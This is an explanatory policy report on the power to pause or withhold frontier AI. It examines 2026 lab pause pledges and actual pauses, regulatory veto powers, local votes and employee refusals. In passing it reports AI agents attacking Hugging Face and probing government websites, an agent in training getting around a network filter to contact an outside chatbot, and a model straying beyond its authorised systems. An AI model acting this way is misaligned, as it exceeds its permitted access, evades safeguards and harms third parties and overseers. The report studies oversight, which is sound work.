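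Later versions soften this a little. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the promises do not cover. However, being free to pause does not commit the company to pausing, and it would have had that freedom anyway.

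The July version also redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools kept progress constant when it would otherwise have halved. A laboratory could therefore rely heavily on automated research without coming under either promise.

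### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' response

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

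In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards were more than any one company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND judges that its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible to meet.

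Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automated research, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The timing lets critics argue that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic can answer that a threshold is a poor basis for a pause if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

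Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, discussed it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

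The commenter is right about the form of the promise. Anthropic's board can approve a new version in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to guard its public mission, and the company only has to publish the change by the day it takes effect. It could therefore drop a stopping clause on the day the clause would have applied. Requiring six months' notice before weakening the policy would at least have kept the clause in force through the next decision. Anthropic did rewrite the policy before it reached the higher levels, which is better than doing so on the eve of a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that openly breaking the commitments is "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

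Williams and Freund also took a fairly favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing the risks that competitors pose, its board and the trust must both approve the report. But they think a pause under the old pledge would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and that a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and announces a release will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any transparency.

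Anthropic's argument about competition depends on an assumption that it does not test. Suppose its next model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's has a 10 percent chance, and the rival will go ahead whatever Anthropic does. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if Anthropic stops and

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 percent

if it continues. The rival's recklessness does not by itself justify continuing, because Anthropic's model adds to the danger. To break even, Anthropic's presence at the frontier would have to cut the rival's risk from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, through its research, its example or its influence on governments. The sum changes if the first company to succeed would shut out the others, since Anthropic's model would then replace the rival's rather than add to it. These numbers are invented, but they show what the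 company would need to establish. Nobody has measured how much a careful developer improves the conduct of its competitors.

If the problem is collective, the remedy is a rule that applies to everyone, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has pushed for one less than its own reasoning requires. Another commenter argues more sharply that leading developers are partly responsible for political will and could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky thinks support for slowing AI has fallen well short of his hopes, and that asking for too much can be harmful.

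### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework has also become less restrictive. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated risk from low to critical. The company could develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was high or lower, and could release it only if that risk was medium or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The 2025 text also called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The halt therefore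 lasts only until OpenAI's leaders decide that the safeguards are good enough, after an internal safety group has reviewed them and made recommendations.

It is unclear how good the safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves OpenAI to decide, and later change, what counts as sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the new version better organised than the old one but complained that it generally left out how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

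OpenAI had to apply the rule in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security controls while continuing to test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

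Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The general version had stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

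OpenAI released the model 27 days after finding that it could not rule out the highest danger level in its framework. The framework had some effect, since the preliminary finding led to stricter controls before anyone had confirmed it. But OpenAI used the finding to supervise the model more closely, not to withhold it. The dangerous ability is still in the model, so the public depends on the protections around it.

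### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, though no law required it. The first large pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training. For two weeks, the company paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

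In late September OpenAI announced another, broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models with tools, a term it said it was defining broadly. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

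A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it was authorised to work on. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

| Episode | What stopped | Type of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Work delayed |
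| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, the latter for several weeks | Work delayed |
| OpenAI, early September | General access to Astra's strongest cyber functions | One product restricted |
| OpenAI, late September | Other work with tools on its most capable models | Work delayed until new safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One product held back |

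OpenAI's late September pause comes closest to withholding a class of systems, and it is the only one of these episodes that concerned a class. It applied to models defined by their capability and use of tools, and it extended to training. In this report's terms, it was a moratorium within one company. But OpenAI meant to resume the same work with better protection, and did not ask whether such systems should exist.

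The shelved release is better evidence that testing can lead to refusal, because a poor result stopped a product the company had planned to sell. The refusal also came late, after the model had been built, and OpenAI reportedly kept the part it could train again. If further training corrects the behaviour, a successor can go on sale. That would be reasonable if training can remove the fault, but someone who thinks nobody can yet control such systems would object to the further training itself.

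### Whether restraint by one company can last

One account of these events is that competition will soon push a company that stops alone to resume work or rewrite its promise. Anthropic's change of policy fits this account, and the company gave competitive pressure as its main reason. The opposing view is that the pauses show voluntary restraint working. OpenAI stopped twice in two months and gave up a planned release without being ordered to by a regulator.

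The pauses refute the strongest version of the first account, that no company in a race can stop at all. They are weaker evidence for long restraint, because the ones whose length is known lasted only weeks. Bostrom put any current lead at a few months, and a company can pause for less time than its lead without falling behind. Both accounts predict short pauses. They differ over what a company would do if its safeguards took a year to develop and a competitor released something better in the meantime, and neither OpenAI's August pause nor Anthropic's tested that.

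The companies also had self-interested reasons to stop, since an AI agent that breaks into another company or probes a government's websites exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and new laws. Voluntary restraint will therefore probably work best against failures that are visible and easy to trace to one developer. It will probably work less well where the harm is gradual or falls on outsiders, or where a model gives no warning before it does serious damage. The pauses at OpenAI were a late form of refusal because they followed incidents.

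Anthropic paused some training several months after dropping its general pledge to pause, so a company that sees good reason to stop can evidently do so without having promised to. A promise matters when the company's leaders would rather continue, and to be effective then, it has to be hard to change and someone else has to be able to check it.

Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, proposed some outside checks on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (not the July letter with a similar title). He set out three steps: evaluators from other organisations working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

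Without embedded evaluators, outsiders learn mostly what a company chooses to publish. An evaluator who watched a training run could report that a company had ignored its own threshold, but she could not stop the run unless the company had given her that power in advance. Coordination on pace would address competition directly, but it is harder to arrange. Competitors who agree to slow down may face antitrust problems, and one large company that stays out can undo much of the benefit. Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because companies can show restraint on their own, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

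On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories include companies that had called for pacing and one that had not, which makes it broader than the pledges on evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help outsiders find out whether a company has kept a promise to stop, but the accord contains no such promise, so a company could comply with it and still train any system it liked.

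## Powers to refuse held by regulators, communities and workers

A developer can usually rewrite its own promise to stop, so the option of withholding a system is more secure when others can also refuse it. Regulators, research institutions, town councils, voters and employees all have some power to refuse AI systems or the things they depend on. These powers differ in how early they apply and in what happens if nobody uses them.

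### Approval before release

Drug approval is the usual model for a regulator's power to refuse. In 1937 a liquid drug killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each finding restarted the 60 days. She was still asking for data when doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required evidence that a medicine works.

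Kelsey could block sales of thalidomide but not trials of it. Merrell had sent tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, and at least 17 children were born with the defects the drug causes. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must now tell the FDA first, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial.

A licensing rule keeps a product off the market unless the regulator approves it, while a duty to report lets the company release the product once it has filed the report, whatever the report contains. Some proposals fall in between. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 proposal to bar developers from deploying a model unless they complied with a federal testing programme. But a developer can comply with testing even if its model does badly, so a rule like this can block such a model only if someone also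 has the power to refuse it.

The FDA can weigh a drug's risks against its benefit for a named disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by. Requiring approval before release also would not prevent damage that a model does earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Powers to block in Europe and Washington

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it itself.

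Article 93 gives the Commission a real power to refuse, but companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission has to notice a problem, investigate it and act, usually while customers are already using the product. Article 93 also does not provide for an order to stop training.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model, as well as its release, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Section 8). The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight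 of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and could do so without warning if the danger left no time to give one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

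Much would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". A government lawyer could therefore argue that the risk must exist now but the disaster can be years away. The developer's lawyer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, objects that officials would learn about many incidents, including escapes from a developer's control that hurt nobody, but could act only on large dangers.

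The order would also be limited to one developer's named models and anything derived from them, so the secretary would need another order for a rival's equally dangerous system. The power is therefore better suited to stopping a product than to withholding a class of systems. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, but an assessor who found an imminent danger could do no more than refer it to the secretary, within 72 hours. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

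### How New York dropped its ban

New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models as part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in the state Senate in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The version the legislature passed in June included neither provision.

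The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a crime that the model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as research and testing. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction.

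MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as applying when the developer itself "determines" that the risk is unreasonable. The bill's text contained no such condition, so a court could have disagreed with the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) makes the opposite mistake by listing the ban under strict liability (liability without fault), even though a developer could have defended itself by showing that the risk was reasonable.

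That standard was the main point of dispute. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what was unreasonable. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance, an industry group, argued that nobody can foresee every harmful use of a product and that companies would not offer advanced models in New York. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) valued the ban because it gave the public some recourse against a company that failed to protect it.

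Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with text almost verbatim from California's SB 53, a transparency law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won some concessions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They did not get the ban restored. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year. The sponsors called the result a victory because it went further than California's law.

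The rewrite passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 in January and the Assembly in March, according to PolicyRisk (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It repealed the earlier text and left out the ban. The original version was due to take effect around 19 March, 90 days after she signed it in December, so the ban may have been in effect for eight days.

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, confirms that the amendment removed the ban. It also attributes the loss of the audits and the whistleblower protections to the amendment, but the legislature had already cut both before June 2025.

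The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing system, the law gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The section on violations no longer mentions injunctions, and the maximum penalties are a tenth of what they were.

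One provision could still support a refusal, because it requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that broke its own promise to stop could therefore owe a penalty. But the company could first change the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would override New York's rules on transparency and incident reporting, though it would let the federal government suspend a model, a power that New York gave up.

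| Law or bill | Who can block | Stage | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines law | The FDA | Human trials and sale | Trials may start, but the drug stays off the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | Mostly after release | The model stays on sale |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or release | Work continues, and any earlier order expires |
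| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | A court, at the attorney general's request | Release or internal use | A dangerous release is illegal, but nobody stops it |
| RAISE Act as amended | Nobody | None | The developer may release the model once it has filed its documents |

### Refusal without a licensing law

The American government has already kept AI models from the public without any of these powers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared it for general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration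 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps function as a licensing system.

The episode shows that a government can stop a leading company from offering a model. The refusal was also quick, which matters a lot for a product that spreads in days. But it was brief. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the administration kept its standards secret, so nobody could tell a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. A president could approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election. The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.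 The FRONTIER Act provides some of this. It would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, though an administration could still claim other grounds.

### Vetoes in research institutions

Institutions other than government can also hold a power of refusal. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a protected veto inside the institutions that produce AI research. A university committee, for example, could stop the transfer or use of a system if it found a credible risk of military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or violations of international law. The veto would not cover research or publication. Committee members would decide collectively, their decisions would be open to appeal, and they would be protected from retaliation. People from the communities at risk would vote as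 equals with the technical experts. Universities could write the veto into contracts, and funders could make it a condition of a grant.

Sahoo and colleagues give three reasons why ethics reviews without a veto fail. Responsibility is spread among so many people that nobody has to stop anything. Institutions that hold back lose money to those that do not. The paperwork also lets everyone feel they have dealt with the problem.

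They illustrate this with a small model. If *n* people in a chain each have a probability *α* of coordinating with the next, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

*α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*.

With six people and *α* at 0.95, enforceable responsibility is about 13 percent. Competition reduces each institution's restraint to 15 percent of its full level. The model multiplies the two, so even a perfect ethics review prevents only about 2 percent of the harm. To represent a veto, the model sets enforceable responsibility to 100 percent and restraint to whatever level the veto requires. Because this assumes that vetoes work, the model's results cannot be evidence that they do.

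They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a historical precedent and treat it as having a veto over nuclear weapons, but its inspectors can only look and report. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Review boards for research on human subjects are a better example. Under American federal rules, a university's officials may not approve a covered study that the board has rejected. Under the same rules, however, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and anyone deciding whether to veto a military use would have to consider those effects.

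The exemption for publication is the proposal's largest gap. Once researchers have published a method or a model's weights, the committee can withhold little, and an army can use the work without signing anything. Extending the veto to publication would close the gap but would let a committee suppress research. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body and that it would not change who funds research. It is also unclear who would speak for an affected community whose members disagree.

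A milder reform is to make institutions consider refusal before they proceed. This makes refusal an option, but it only helps if the decision-maker is willing to refuse. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an American agency planning a major project has to compare it with alternatives, including taking no action. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions, even if an informed decision is unwise, so an agency can consider taking no action and still go ahead with the project. Canada's federal government requires departments to score automated decision systems for impact before using them. The score mainly determines which safeguards apply, although systems in the highest category also need approval from a committee of ministers.

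### Council votes on police surveillance

More than 20 American cities and counties require their elected council to vote in public before the police acquire surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California adopted the first such ordinance in 2016, and the American Civil Liberties Union has promoted a model version since. Typically, the department publishes a report on the technology's effects and a policy for its use, residents comment at a hearing, and the council decides. The department then reports each year on its use of the technology. The design of these ordinances nearly ensures that they meet the first three of the four conditions for an open option.

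Refusals seem to be uncommon, although there is no good national count. Seattle's council spent years reviewing technologies that city departments already had, and mostly let the departments keep using them. In San Diego, a volunteer privacy board recommended in 2023 that the council reject the police department's streetlight cameras and license plate readers, but the council approved them. In 2024, Nashville's council narrowly rejected software that would have given the police access to private cameras.

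The number of rejections understates the effect of the ordinances, because police departments may avoid making requests they expect a council to reject. The ordinances also let a council change its mind. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that allowed the police to kill suspects with remote-controlled robots, under a state law that requires a similar vote on military equipment. The supervisors reversed the decision after a week of protests. San Diego's license plate readers came back before a council committee in October 2026, and this time the committee voted to end their use.

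A procedure of this kind is easy to weaken without repealing it. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy. By the time the supervisors consider the policy, officers will have cases that depend on the technology.

### Votes on data centres and opinion polls

In November 2026 voters used local ballot measures to withhold data centres, which AI companies need. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, which rejected a proposed review requirement. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports that voters had favoured limits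 in 46 of the year's 47 measures by 13 November, with four more votes due in December. Other counts differ slightly, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that found 44 restrictive measures.

Some headlines exaggerated what the voters had decided. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that all ten states had voted to ban data centres, but the votes were local, and Bonatesta lists only five full bans and twelve partial ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many of the other measures set limits, such as a cap of 25 megawatts or a delay of 180 days. Among the strictest measures was a ten-year ban in Kansas on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which stands unless the public votes to lift it.

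These votes are weak evidence of whether people want AI withheld. Most reported objections are to local costs and nuisances, such as electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of open land. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that residents brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. These accounts come from campaigners and analysts, not from an exit poll about motives. A company that paid for its own power and built somewhere quiet might satisfy many of these voters.

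The votes also block a data centre site, not an AI system. If each town independently had a 95 percent chance of refusing a data centre, a developer who could try 50 towns would still have a 92 percent chance that at least one would accept. National Law Review adds that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that existing centres may become more valuable because new ones are harder to build. Local bans could therefore strengthen the companies that built first.

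Pollsters have asked about superintelligence more directly. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, the group that later drafted the British bill. Sixty percent supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about "superhuman" AI. The institute reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable.

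The American figure combines people who want a moratorium with people who want a prohibition. Campaigners for restrictions paid for both polls, and few people would reject the condition "proven safe". Support might be lower if the question mentioned new medicines or a Chinese lead. Still, majorities of this size make it hard for a government to claim that the public would not accept a halt.

### Workers

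Employees can refuse earlier than anyone else, because a company cannot build a system without them. In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

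Google's commitment lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and work with companies on national security. The protest had withheld Google's labour for some years, but Project Maven went on without the company. In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for its software.

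A company that refuses a government customer can face the same problem. The Center for American Progress describes a long fight between the Defense Department and Anthropic that began in February 2026, after Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work. OpenAI signed its own contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

Staff can avoid this problem by supporting laws that would bind every company. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies backed a California safety bill in 2024, though the governor vetoed it. Support for the 2026 bills is harder to measure. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly supported the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but his statement does not show what his colleagues think. Employees who speak out also risk their jobs. California protects those at frontier developers who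 disclose catastrophic risks, but Cooley notes that New York's amended law has no such protection.

Workers may also use their power to keep a company going. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company, but staff who could all move to Microsoft had more power in practice. A board that tried to stop a profitable project might face a similar revolt, especially if employees owned shares.

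### When vetoes multiply

If regulators, communities and workers could all refuse AI systems, useful ones might never get built. The legal scholar Michael Heller called a related problem the tragedy of the anticommons. In Moscow in the early 1990s, many agencies and owners had rights over each shop, and any of them could block its use, so shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks on the pavement outside.

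Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of useful systems and catches 40 percent of dangerous ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If one reviewer holds a veto, 90 percent of the useful systems and 60 percent of the dangerous ones get through. If five reviewers each hold a veto, 59 percent of the useful systems and 8 percent of the dangerous ones do. That would be a good trade-off for systems that might kill thousands of people, but a very bad one for software that schedules hospital appointments.

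Supporters of vetoes can reply that most vetoes do not accumulate in this way. A developer needs only one town to accept its data centre, and a company that loses a police contract in one city can sell to the next. Vetoes accumulate only where a project needs everybody's consent. So a government can allow local refusals and limit vetoes that apply everywhere to narrow classes of dangerous systems, requiring written reasons and a right of appeal.

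Deadlines would also help, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. If a project is approved when the reviewer doesn't respond, an overworked reviewer cannot block it by neglect, but she may let a dangerous one through. Kelsey worked under such a deadline, and thalidomide stayed off the American market only because she objected each time before time ran out.
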